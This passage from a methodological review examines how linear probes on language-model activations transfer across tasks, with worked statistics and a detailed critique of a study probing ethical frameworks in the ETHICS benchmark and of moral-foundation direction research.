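because the difference between two scores has mean 2cd and standard deviation √2. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the same formula in terms of d′, the distance between the class means in units of their spread, which is 2cd here.

| Trained on | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 64% | 99.8% |
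| B | 77% | 92% | 77% |
| C | 99.8% | 64% | 99.8% |

The rows for A and C are now identical, as they should be. AUROC does not measure whether anyone could use the probe on the target without further labels, since a high value means only that some good cutoff exists. It also differs from the share of matched pairs that a probe ranks correctly. The two members of a pair usually share a topic, so any effect of the topic on the score cancels within the pair but not in the AUROC.

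Calibration error measures whether a probe's stated probabilities deserve belief. Sort the target cases into bins by the probe's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it picks, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. A probe that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time in every bin has an error of 0.3. A probe can have an error of zero and still be useless, for example if it gives every case a probability of 50% on a balanced target.

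Xu and colleagues reported errors above 0.4 for some transfers between ethical frameworks. The probes remained confident even where they failed, which the team took as a sign that the frameworks share features in the model's activations. The artificial example suggests that researchers should expect high confidence by default when a transfer fails. A probe trained on task A gives a case with score s a probability of σ(4s), so it is confident about any case far from the cutoff. On a task whose direction is at right angles to A's, the scatter alone puts most cases far enough from the cutoff to produce high confidence. The probe's accuracy is 50%, its average confidence is 87%, and its calibration error is 0.37, although the tasks share nothing.

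### Accuracy well below 50%

A probe whose output is unrelated to the labels should score about 50% on a balanced target, so a score of 30% on 1,000 cases is strong evidence of a relationship. In the artificial example, a cosine of −0.26 gives that score when d = 2, because the probe separates the classes but reverses the labels. If the cosine is positive, a misplaced cutoff alone can't produce such a score, because shifting the target cases, however far, only lowers accuracy on a balanced target towards 50%.

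The first thing to check is how the labels are coded. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, "1" means wrong, so a probe trained on it and tested on data where "1" means acceptable will be scored backwards. The second is whether the target dataset contains both classes. The 0.0% score on HarmBench, for instance, is not evidence of a reversal, because HarmBench has only one class.

If both checks pass, the probe has probably learned a feature that correlates positively with the label in the source data but negatively in the target data. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, giving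 an AUROC near 0. In those layers, the activations separated true from false mostly along a direction whose meaning reverses when a sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers transferred well.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes trained on how probable a text is detected true statements well in datasets where those statements were more probable than false ones, but did worse than chance in some datasets where they were less probable. A moral probe that tracks emotional warmth could likewise score below chance if the target dataset contained many kindly worded betrayals. Reversing the labels afterwards would raise the score, but it would hide the most informative part of the result, which is the evidence that the probe tracks something other than morality.

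### Asymmetry from unequal difficulty

The usual measure of asymmetric transfer is a simple difference:

asymmetry = Acc(A → B) − Acc(B → A)

For tasks A and B in the artificial example, this is 60% − 70%, or −10 points. The difference arises because A's classes lie twice as far apart as B's, so an imperfect probe makes fewer mistakes on them. The cosine is 0.26 for both transfers, and neither task has a broader or richer concept behind it. Even two tasks with identical directions would show a 14-point asymmetry if one had d = 2 and the other d = 1, since the probe from the harder task would score 98% on the easier one and the reverse transfer would score 84%.

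Neuroscientists met this problem earlier when they trained classifiers on one kind of brain scan and tested them on another. In *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) simulated pairs of datasets with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. Classifiers trained on the noisier set and tested on the cleaner one did better than those trained and tested the other way round, by more than 10 points when the noise levels differed enough. Published studies of real scans showed the same tendency, which some of the researchers had attributed to how the brain works.

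Hu and colleagues use the asymmetry score to compare English and Chinese moral probes, and take a large value as a sign that the language whose probe transfers better has the broader concept. Unequal difficulty is one problem with this interpretation. Another is that even when a difference in breadth causes the asymmetry, the probe for the narrower concept may transfer better. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated real differences in breadth, by making the informative points in one scan a subset of those in the other, and the classifier trained on the narrower set transferred better.

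The home scores on the diagonal give a quick check on whether dataset difficulty explains an asymmetry in transfer. If they are 98% and 84%, the probe from the harder dataset should be expected to transfer better, and only an asymmetry beyond that needs explaining. If they are equal, difficulty is a much less likely explanation, although a badly placed cutoff can still produce an asymmetry. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting both directions but using the better score to judge whether the datasets share anything. That seems reasonable for this narrow question, provided that the better score isn't high by chance because many scores were compared.

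### When only the cutoff fails

Task C shows how a shift in scores can hide a direction that two tasks share. The probe trained on A scores acceptable cases around +2 and unacceptable ones around −2 on A, but around +5 and +1 on C. With the cutoff still at 0, it classifies nearly every acceptable case in C correctly but only 16% of the unacceptable ones, for an accuracy of 58%. It still ranks the cases as well as it did on A, and moving the cutoff to 3 restores accuracy to 98%.

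Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found that a probe can transfer poorly because of its cutoff rather than its direction. They used the difference of class means in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT to find a direction that separates questions a passage answers from questions it doesn't. For each of four datasets, they set a cutoff on held-out cases, then applied the direction and cutoff to the other three. Some transfers looked poor, but when they plotted the scores, the two kinds of question were separate in every dataset and only the best cutoff differed. When they kept the direction and reset the cutoff on labelled cases from the target dataset, the transferred directions came within 2.6 points, on average, of directions computed on the target itself.

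They also tried the directions on SelfAware, a collection in which questions are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a lack of scientific consensus. One direction had an F1 score of 54 with the old cutoff and 79 with a new one. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier flags.) A researcher who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model treats the two kinds of unanswerable question as unrelated.

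Detectors for harmful content have the same weakness. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes classifiers whose cutoffs were meant to give false alarms on 5% of harmless cases but gave them on around 60% in some new image collections. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for rule violations from ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, rotating through all eleven. The average AUROC was 0.73, so the direction carried over to some extent, but using a fixed cutoff across domains raised the false alarm rate to between 77% and 94%.

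The ranking and the cutoff often fail together. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, and set a cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe ones. The same cutoff caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84, so a new cutoff could have recovered only part of the lost performance.

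One way to repair a cutoff without target labels is to move it to the average score of the target cases. This works perfectly for task C if the classes are equal in size. If 80% of the cases are acceptable, the average lies too close to the scores of the acceptable cases, and accuracy reaches only 83%. With labels, one can choose the cutoff directly, but the cases used to choose it must stay out of the test set. *Unimodal Shortcuts* used the same harmless cases to choose the cutoff and to test it, which makes its repairs look better than they are. Either way, papers should also report the unrepaired accuracy. Deploying the probe as a monitor requires a cutoff that carries over, but testing whether two kinds of moral judgment share a direction depends mainly on the ranking.

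### Comparing with a probe trained on the target

A transfer AUROC of 64% is far below what a probe trained on the target achieves if that probe reaches 92%, but close to it if that probe reaches 66%. The target's own probe shows how much a linear probe can get out of these activations, provided that it has about as many training cases as the source probe had.

Dividing one accuracy's gain over chance by the other's is the obvious comparison, but it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. From B to A the transferred probe keeps 42% of the gain, and from A to B it keeps 30%. It works better to convert each AUROC into a separation first, as Tsatsos does:

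share kept = Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the transferred probe) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the target's own probe)

Applying Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ, which removes both the asymmetry and the shift in the artificial example. This gives 0.26, the true cosine, both from A to B and from B to A, and 1 between A and C.

Real activations follow the formula only loosely. Tsatsos applied it to probes trained on four base models and transferred to reasoning models made from them by further training. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30° to 35°, so the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that the probes ignore. The formula also becomes unstable when the target's own probe is nearly perfect, because Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as AUROC approaches 100%.

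The comparison needs a lower reference point as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the two reference points the floor and the ceiling. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, the ceiling is what the full input can predict, and the probe's result is its position between them:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a task where the ceiling is known exactly. When the data changed, the ceiling for one quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about it. The probe's score for that quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of headroom rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score didn't reflect a worse representation.

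A transferred moral probe can be measured by the ratio of its gain over a floor to the full distance between that floor and a ceiling. The floor can be the score of a word-count classifier trained on the same source, and the ceiling can be the score of the target's own probe. If these are 60% and 90%, a transferred probe that scores 70% has covered a third of the distance. The choice of floor can change the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues obtained 0.73 on unfamiliar datasets, which was better than the 0.56 average for random directions but the same as the score of a word-count classifier. When the floor is well below chance because words that indicate one label in the source indicate the opposite label in the target, Garg advises against using the ratio and reports the raw score instead.

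### Sampling error

An accuracy p measured on n independent cases has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points on 1,000 cases and 5 points on 100. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so 53% on 1,000 cases is barely distinguishable from chance, and 58% on 100 cases isn't distinguishable from it. An asymmetry score is the difference between two accuracies, so it includes the error in both. For accuracies of 60% and 70%, each on 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. The 10-point difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a 3-point difference could be.

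A matrix contains many transfers, so some can also score above chance by luck. Five datasets give 20 transfers. If all 20 were at chance and their errors were independent, the best would average about 53% accuracy with 1,000 test cases each, or 59% with 100.

The formula understates the uncertainty in two common situations. Many ETHICS items come in groups of near-copies, so 1,000 items may contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent items would, and it is better to resample whole groups than single items. The formula also treats the probe as fixed, although a different sample of training cases would have given a slightly different direction. Retraining on resampled source data accounts for this variation. Averaging over cross-validation folds only partly accounts for it, because the folds share training data. Any two of Tsatsos's eight folds shared six of their seven training groups,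 and Tsatsos warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

### Choosing the layer without looking at the target

Testing a probe at every layer on the target data and reporting the best result is the easiest way to find transfer that isn't there. If probes at 32 layers were all at chance and their errors were independent, the best one would average about 60% accuracy on 100 target cases. Neighboring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but when layers truly differ, the choice of layer can determine whether an experiment shows no transfer or strong transfer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports results for a probe trained on prompts that instruct a model to deceive and tested on responses in which it deceived without instruction. The probe's accuracy was 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30, 87% at layer 35 and 85%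 at layer 40.

Sadhu and colleagues guard against this by dividing each domain's cases into four parts. They compute the direction on one, choose the layer on another, set the cutoff on a third, and use the last only for the final test. Xu and colleagues used a depth where transfer peaked, but they used the same relative depth for every pair of frameworks in all six models, which is less of a problem than picking a layer for each pair.

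Choosing the layer on source data removes the bias but may pick a poor layer. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, yet at layer 4 they ranked negated statements backwards, so the source scores gave no reason to prefer the middle layers. Tsatsos uses a more demanding procedure, which leaves out one type of source prompt at a time and picks the layer where the probe does best on the type left out. With five ethical frameworks, a researcher could similarly choose the layer for a transfer from deontology to justice by looking only at transfers among the four frameworks other than justice. It also helps to plot the transfer score at every layer, so readers can see whether a result holds over a broad range of layers or at only one.

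## Transfer between ethical frameworks

Xu and colleagues at EPFL asked whether a language model represents ethical frameworks separately or reduces them to a single scale from bad to good. In March 2026 they published transfer matrices for six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the five parts of ETHICS as the frameworks. They concluded that the models represent the frameworks separately but with a good deal of overlap, and that uneven transfer rules out a single good/bad direction. Transfer was uneven, but the five tasks also differ in many ways unrelated to ethics, so the results support a weaker conclusion.

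### How the EPFL team ran the test

The team turned every ETHICS item into a question with the answers (A) and (B), and trained logistic regressions on the activations at the prompt's last token in every layer. They then built each model's matrix from the layer 65% of the way through the model (layer 52 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct).

Each part of ETHICS had its own question. For deontology it was "Should this scenario occur?", for virtue "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" and for utilitarianism "Which is preferable?" A probe can't use the question to predict labels within a part, because every example there has the same one. But when the probe is tested on another part, the new question could shift all of the target's activations together and leave the probe's cutoff in the wrong place. The team scaled the activations using the mean and spread of the training data, which would not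 remove such a shift.

The deontology question also doesn't match its label. The label records whether an excuse is reasonable, such as "But I don't drink soda" as a reason not to open someone else's soda, while the question is "Should this scenario occur?" A probe can still learn the label because the excuse is in the prompt, but it isn't simply detecting the model's answer to the question.

### What the probes scored

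Four scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct show the range. The home scores are each probe's best at any layer, while the transfer scores come from layer 52.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Virtue | about 95% |
| Utilitarianism | Utilitarianism | about 84% |
| Deontology | Virtue | 67% |
| Commonsense | Justice | 51% |

More generally, the deontology and utilitarianism probes transferred moderately well in Llama, and the justice and commonsense probes transferred badly.

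The team's main example of partial transfer is the probe trained on deontology, which reaches 67% accuracy on virtue items. If those items were evenly split between the two labels and the cutoff suited them, this accuracy would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.27 between the directions of the deontology and virtue probes. That would fit the integration picture, in which the directions are distinct but share a component.

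But in the original virtue items, which come in groups of five, only one trait in five fits. The benchmark's random baseline for getting a whole group right reflects this split: it is 8.2%, the

result of guessing "fits" a fifth of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). A classifier that always chose "does not fit" would therefore score 80%, and one that ignored the text and chose "does not fit" 78% of the time would score 67%. Unless the team rebalanced the test items, the 67% could be almost no evidence of transfer. Balanced accuracy or AUROC would show whether it is. The same imbalance makes the home score of 95% less impressive and casts some doubt on the team's view that models encode virtue more readily than utilitarianism.

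Even if probes do transfer between deontology and virtue tasks, the transfer may not come from a shared representation of morality. A deontology item pairs a request with an excuse, or a role with a duty, and a virtue item pairs a behavior with a trait. In both, the label depends on whether the second piece of text fits the first. A direction that represents this fit would help with both tasks but be useless for judging whether someone acted wrongly.

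The 51% from commonsense to justice is harder to explain by label coding. In ETHICS, "1" means wrong in the commonsense part and reasonable in the justice part. The team writes that the commonsense items needed only standard formatting, which suggests that they kept the original coding. But reversing the labels would only change 51% to 49%. The difference in meaning between "wrong" and "unreasonable" is a more likely explanation.

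The meaning of the labels can't fully explain the matrix, though. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which also used the benchmark, describes deontology and justice in almost the same words, as assessing whether a statement is reasonable. A justice probe should therefore do well on deontology at least, yet the team describes justice probes as failing badly when transferred. Either the two kinds of reasonableness differ more in the activations than the descriptions suggest, or the change of question impaired the transfer.

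### The pattern depends on the model

In all six models, probes do much better at home than away, but the models differ in which transfers fail.

| Model | Most notable transfers |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (base model) | Commonsense probes fail on virtue. Deontology probes are extremely overconfident on utilitarianism |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Probes from other parts score near chance on virtue, but virtue probes transfer moderately well |
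| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Commonsense probes fail on all four other parts |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Virtue is isolated from the other parts |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | The same pattern as in the 7B model, and the strongest isolation of virtue in any model |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Best scores overall, with moderate transfer from deontology and utilitarianism |

In Mistral, even the deontology probe scored near chance on virtue, so the team's main example of partial transfer does not hold for all their models. The two Qwen models, the only pair from one family at different sizes, had similar results. This suggests that a model's training matters more than its size here, but one pair is weak evidence.

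Xu and colleagues suggest that the commonsense failures in DeepSeek's model may come from Chinese traditions of moral thought, since ETHICS reflects Western norms. This is possible, but the Qwen models also come from a Chinese company, Alibaba, and the part of ETHICS on which they are unusual is virtue. Label coding may be a simpler explanation. If "1" still meant wrong for commonsense, a commonsense probe that had found a general good/bad direction would score below 50% on any part where "1" means good. These scores would look like failed transfer but would be evidence of a shared direction. Scores well below 50% would point to such a reversal, and scores near 50% would count against it.

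### Transfer peaks in the middle layers

In all six models, transfer was best around 60% to 65% of the way through the layers. The team's plots compare only four depths (1%, 25%, 65% and 94% in Gemma), so they show that transfer is better in the middle than at either end but don't locate the peak precisely. In the two largest models, transfer changed little between 25% and 65%, so the exact choice of layer probably matters less.

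Home scores in the smaller models level off by about layer 20, at roughly 83% to 93%. In Llama, some keep improving until about layer 60, although deontology peaks at layer 30. Probes on Llama's later layers do well on the separate tasks but transfer poorly, and the loss is largest for justice and deontology.

The team interprets this as specialization, in which the model first extracts general ethical features and then separates them by framework. The late decline could also result from the five parts asking different questions. In layers closer to the output, the last token's activation may increasingly reflect the answer to the particular question in the prompt, so the activations would have less in common even if the model's ethics were unified. Asking the same question in all five parts and checking whether the decline remains would help distinguish these explanations.

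### Failing probes stay confident

Some of these transfers had a calibration error above 0.4, which is very large. If a probe performs at chance and is overconfident throughout, an error this large means its average confidence is above 90%.

Averaging the probes' predictions worked better than using the prediction of whichever probe was most confident on each item. A probe's confidence is therefore probably not a good way to choose the right framework for a case.

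The high confidence is little evidence that the frameworks share ethical content, although the team took it as a sign of shared features. The artificial example showed that a probe can be very confident on an unrelated task. The change of question could have the same effect by pushing all the target cases far to one side of the cutoff. The high confidence is therefore a good reason not to trust a transferred probe's probabilities.

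### The conflict score

Xu and colleagues next tested whether a model answers less consistently when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. They measured the disagreement with a conflict score:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

The deontology and utilitarianism probes give the label "1" probabilities p_d and p_u. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. If p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the probabilities differ by 0.7, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If p_u were 0.45 instead, the probabilities would still differ by 0.45, but the utilitarianism probe's confidence would be only 0.1, and C would fall to 0.045. C is therefore high only when both probes are confident and they disagree.

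The probes for this experiment came from a later layer, 90% of the way through each model. The team sampled 100 scenarios from the quarter with the highest conflict scores and 100 from the quarter with the lowest. They had the model answer each one ten times at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that makes its choices more random than usual, and computed the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

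where pᵢ is the share of the ten responses that gave answer i. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an 8–2 split has 0.72 and a 5–5 split has 1.

| Model | Scenarios analyzed | Correlation of conflict and entropy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

All three correlations are statistically significant after correction for testing three models, but they are modest. Conflict accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy, and sampling only the two extremes tends to make a correlation larger than it would be across all scenarios.

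The team says that filtering out scenarios without valid answers left 62 of 200 for Mistral and Llama, but also that fewer than 5% of responses lacked a clear choice. That is fewer than 100 of a model's 2,000 responses, so dropping every scenario with even one unclear response would still have left more than 100 scenarios. Some further exclusion must have happened, and it could have affected the correlation.

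Item difficulty is the bigger problem, and the team acknowledges it. An ambiguous or complicated scenario might make the probes disagree and also make the model's answers vary, without either causing the other. A partial correlation would remove the effect of a measured difficulty D:

r(C,H | D) = (r_CH − r_CD · r_HD) / √((1 − r_CD²)(1 − r_HD²))

If difficulty had a correlation of 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, controlling for it would reduce Mistral's correlation of 0.36 between the two to zero. If it had a correlation of 0.4 with both, 0.24 would remain, which is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level with 62 scenarios. The team proposes running this analysis with measures of difficulty such as the probability the model assigns to the text and the gap between its scores for the two answers. The team's preliminary analysis suggests that difficulty may contribute to both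 conflict and entropy.

It is also unclear whether C measures a conflict between ethical theories. The deontology probe estimates whether an excuse or duty is reasonable, and the utilitarianism probe estimates whether option A is the more pleasant event. An item about opening a soda doesn't contain two events to compare, so the utilitarianism probe's output on it is also a transfer result. Transferred probes are often wrong with high confidence, so a high conflict score may often be the result of such an error.

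Another weakness of Llama's scores is that nearly half of its test scenarios had a conflict score of zero. When the team retrained the probes on resampled data, the scores stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.76 between versions. But the sets of scenarios in the lowest quarter, which supplied half of the comparison, overlapped by only 29% (the scenarios in both sets as a share of those in either).

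### What the team's later checks change

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran the paraphrase and steering checks described earlier, and they reported both even though neither helped their case. Predictions on original and reworded items correlated only weakly, so some of the transfer between frameworks may come from shared phrasing, and some of the failures may occur because two parts of ETHICS phrase things differently.

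Steering changed the model's preference for A or B without improving its ethical accuracy. This is a particular problem for the utilitarianism probe, because its label is the letter of the more pleasant option, with "1" meaning A. If the other prompts also tied "1" to one letter, a probe that detected which letter the model was about to choose could transfer between all five parts without representing any ethics. This might explain the moderate transfer from utilitarianism in Llama. Shuffling the letters in every part, independently of the moral labels, would test this explanation.

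However, a lack of improvement under steering is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on ETHICS can be insensitive to steering. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a "consequentialist" direction derived from changes of context. The best of 11 steering strengths raised average accuracy across the five parts only from 65.5% to 65.7%. Accuracy stayed at 49.7% on deontology and 50.1% on justice at every strength. The model probably gave the same answer to nearly every item in those two parts, in which case accuracy could not have revealed a moderate change in its judgments. A shift in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers would be easier to detect.

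### Does uneven transfer rule out a single good/bad direction?

The team reasons that if a model had only one good/bad direction, probes trained on any framework would recover it and transfer equally well to the others. That follows only if the labels in all five parts track the direction, the parts are about equally hard, and a probe's cutoff for one part also works for the others.

A model could represent the morality of all conduct along a single direction and still show poor probe transfer between some ethical frameworks. Like any capable model, it would also represent whether a reason supports a claim, whether an adjective fits a description and whether an experience is pleasant. A commonsense probe trained on this model would find the moral direction, but a justice probe would mostly find the direction for good reasons, a virtue probe the one for fitting adjectives, and a utilitarianism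 probe the one for pleasantness. Commonsense would then transfer to justice at about chance and virtue would look isolated, much as in the published matrices.

Unequal task difficulty and misplaced cutoffs could also make transfer asymmetric. If probes for two tasks had identical directions and well-placed cutoffs but scored 95% and 84% on their own tasks, transfer accuracy would differ by 11 points between the two directions of transfer. If a linear probe could reach 90% on justice, a cutoff misplaced by about 3.3 standard deviations along a fully shared direction would be enough to reduce transfer accuracy to 51%. That is a large shift, but it is hard to rule out without an AUROC because the question changes between tasks.

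Xu and colleagues also argue that uneven transfer is evidence against reliance on surface cues, because a probe that had learned generic cues would transfer equally well everywhere. But transfer would also be uneven if the deontology and virtue items shared a surface cue that the justice items lack. Finding similar patterns in several model families does little to rule this out, since all six models processed the same items with the same questions.

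The results still support a narrower finding that, with the benchmark's labels and the team's prompts, a probe trained on one part of ETHICS is usually a poor substitute for a probe trained on another. This holds in all six models, which is enough to reject the idea that any one of these probes is a general detector of ethical acceptability. It doesn't show whether the models also have a direction that ranks acceptable conduct above unacceptable conduct across frameworks. The team suggests that Llama's many zero-conflict scenarios might mean that its frameworks partly merge into such a distinction. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, which covers 13 models, reports both separate directions and a subspace that the frameworks share.

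### Other tests across frameworks

An older experiment that used a different method found much better transfer. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned separate copies of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts of ETHICS. They then tested the copies on the short commonsense items, where guessing scores 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on commonsense |
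|---|---|
| Virtue | 77.1% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| All three models combined | 82.3% |

The difference may come largely from how Takeshita and colleagues translated each model's task into a judgment of conduct. They presented each action to the deontology model as a duty of someone who says "I am a human". They used the virtue model to find which of 695 traits best fitted the action, and a sentiment dictionary to decide whether that trait was good or bad. The utilitarianism model scored each action for pleasantness, and the researchers set the cutoff using 1,000 labelled commonsense examples. Because those labels came from the target task, the utilitarianism result is not a strict transfer.

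These results show that training on one part of ETHICS can carry over to everyday judgments when the researchers make the answers comparable. They don't contradict the EPFL matrices, because fine-tuning changes the whole model and none of the three tests has justice as its target. It's still unclear whether what carries over is moral, because the virtue score depends on the sentiment of the traits, and a model that only recognized unpleasant events would get many commonsense items right.

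The combined model's advantage is equally ambiguous. It might mean that the three frameworks contribute different moral information, but averaging three noisy measures of a single good/bad quality would also improve accuracy.

Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral judgments, had large advantages on deontology and virtue but not on utilitarianism. Jiang and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 examples, it scored 84.9% on utilitarianism, against 82.8% for T5, a general-purpose language model without the moral training. This small gap would be expected if the utilitarian items mostly test knowledge of what is pleasant, although T5's high score also left less room for improvement.

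*Rule vs. Consequence* comes closer to a fair comparison of judging conduct by rules and by consequences, because most of its prompts end with the same kind of question. A typical prompt cites a social rule or mentions "the outcomes and effects on those involved", then asks whether the action is acceptable. Eugenie Shi of Stanford trained one probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable items across both framings. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the items' positions along the probe's direction correlated with acceptability at 0.86 to 0.91 and with the framing at below 0.06. The probe in Qwen2.5-7B correctly classified every held-out item from the same benchmarks.

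One direction can separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct in both rule-framed and consequence-framed items, which is compatible with a shared good/bad direction. But the probe was trained on both framings, so this doesn't show transfer, since a probe can do well on two unrelated tasks by pointing halfway between their directions. The obvious next step would be to train a probe on rule-framed items alone and test it on consequence-framed ones.

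The same study shows that a change of template can badly hurt transfer. The probe that tells rule framing from consequence framing did well on three of the four sources left out of its training, but scored only 51.7% on the fourth, 60 items from the deontology part of ETHICS. In those items, both framings open with the same excuse and differ only in the question that follows. Shi points out that the direction trained without these items still had a cosine of 0.835 with the one trained on all the sources. But the two directions shared most of their training data, so they would be similar whether or not they worked on deontology. When the commonsense items were left out instead, the cosine was lower, at 0.777, but accuracy was 100%.

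Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences call for opposite verdicts on the same scenario. ETHICS leaves out such dilemmas, so neither the EPFL study nor the DeBERTa experiment tested them. These pairs are a much better test for separate frameworks, because a probe that gives each scenario the same verdict under both framings must get exactly one question in each pair wrong. Qwen2.5-7B itself answered 40% of the rule-framed questions and 80% of the consequence-framed ones correctly. With only ten questions of each kind, even that difference could easily be chance.

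## Comparing moral directions and swapping one for another

Transfer accuracy depends on how similar two directions are, but also on how hard the target is to classify and where the cutoff is set. Two other tests compare directions without using accuracy. One measures the angle between independently trained directions, such as one for each moral foundation. The other, steering, adds one framework's direction to a model's activations and checks whether the answers change as they would with another framework's direction. The results can seem contradictory because directions that are nearly perpendicular can be interchangeable for steering.

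### What an angle can show

Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. OLMo-2 1B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.022. A cosine similarity of 0.26 is therefore about twelve standard deviations above the value expected by chance, even though it looks small and corresponds to an angle of 75°.

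Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though. A model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two probes may align with the same high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to their concepts. A better baseline is the cosine between probes for other concepts, trained by the same method on the same number of examples.

Small training sets make related directions look less alike than they are. Suppose each of two trained directions has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and their errors are independent. A true cosine of 0.41 would then appear as 0.26 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.41). So a low cosine can mean that two concepts differ, or just that there were too few examples.

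### Six foundation directions

By this standard, Reblitz-Richardson's six moral-versus-neutral directions clearly overlap, with a mean cosine of 0.26 against 0.013 for the six non-moral concepts. Resampling the training pairs gave an interval of 0.20 to 0.24 for the difference between these means. The interval lies just below the raw difference because resampling adds noise, which lowers cosines slightly. The non-moral probes all reached 100% accuracy at some layer, so their low cosine doesn't mean they failed to learn their concepts.

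The comparison is less decisive than the numbers make it look, because the moral foundations are six varieties of one subject, while the non-moral concepts include largely unrelated ones such as tense, topic and grammaticality. Six kinds of illness, each with its own matched neutral sentences, might well share a direction too. The comparison also lacks a control for emotional tone.

At layer 7, the cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The average cosine was about 0.26 both within the individualizing and binding groups and between them, so foundations don't appear to be more alike within a group, although Moral Foundations Theory suggests they should be. Liberty, an individualizing foundation, was closer to loyalty and authority (0.32 each) than to care (0.22) or fairness (0.24). But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups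 of three, so even a perfect match with the theory could not have reached statistical significance.

The shared component appears early in training. The mean cosine was 0.06 in the untrained model, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, and then declined to 0.29 by step 36,000. All the models in the study are base models, so instruction tuning can't have caused the overlap. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had slightly lower cosines, between 0.19 and 0.24 depending on the layer.

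The results are weaker when the dataset changes. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions for the larger model from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios written and validated by psychologists. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty), while directions for different foundations within the same dataset had mean cosines of 0.41 and 0.62. On average, then, a foundation's direction was more similar to those of other foundations in the same dataset than to the direction for the same foundation in the other dataset.

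This is partly an artifact. The second set used only five vignettes per foundation, which makes its directions noisy, and comparing every foundation with the same neutral texts raises the cosines within a dataset. All six cross-dataset cosines were positive, so something carries over between datasets. But calling any of these directions *the* care direction would be premature, and even the first set is imprecise, with only 32 training pairs per foundation.

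### What the dilemmas add

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Each probe separates one type of dilemma from matched neutral sentences. The measure of overlap is

S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane of two foundation directions‖²

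S is 1 if the dilemma direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it. S averaged 0.118 for the two foundations in conflict and 0.044 for pairs of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. If a dilemma direction is equally close to both foundations in a pair, these averages correspond to cosines of about 0.27 and 0.17 with each foundation. The S values come from the best layer for each dilemma type, but the averages over all layers show the same pattern (0.091 and 0.039).

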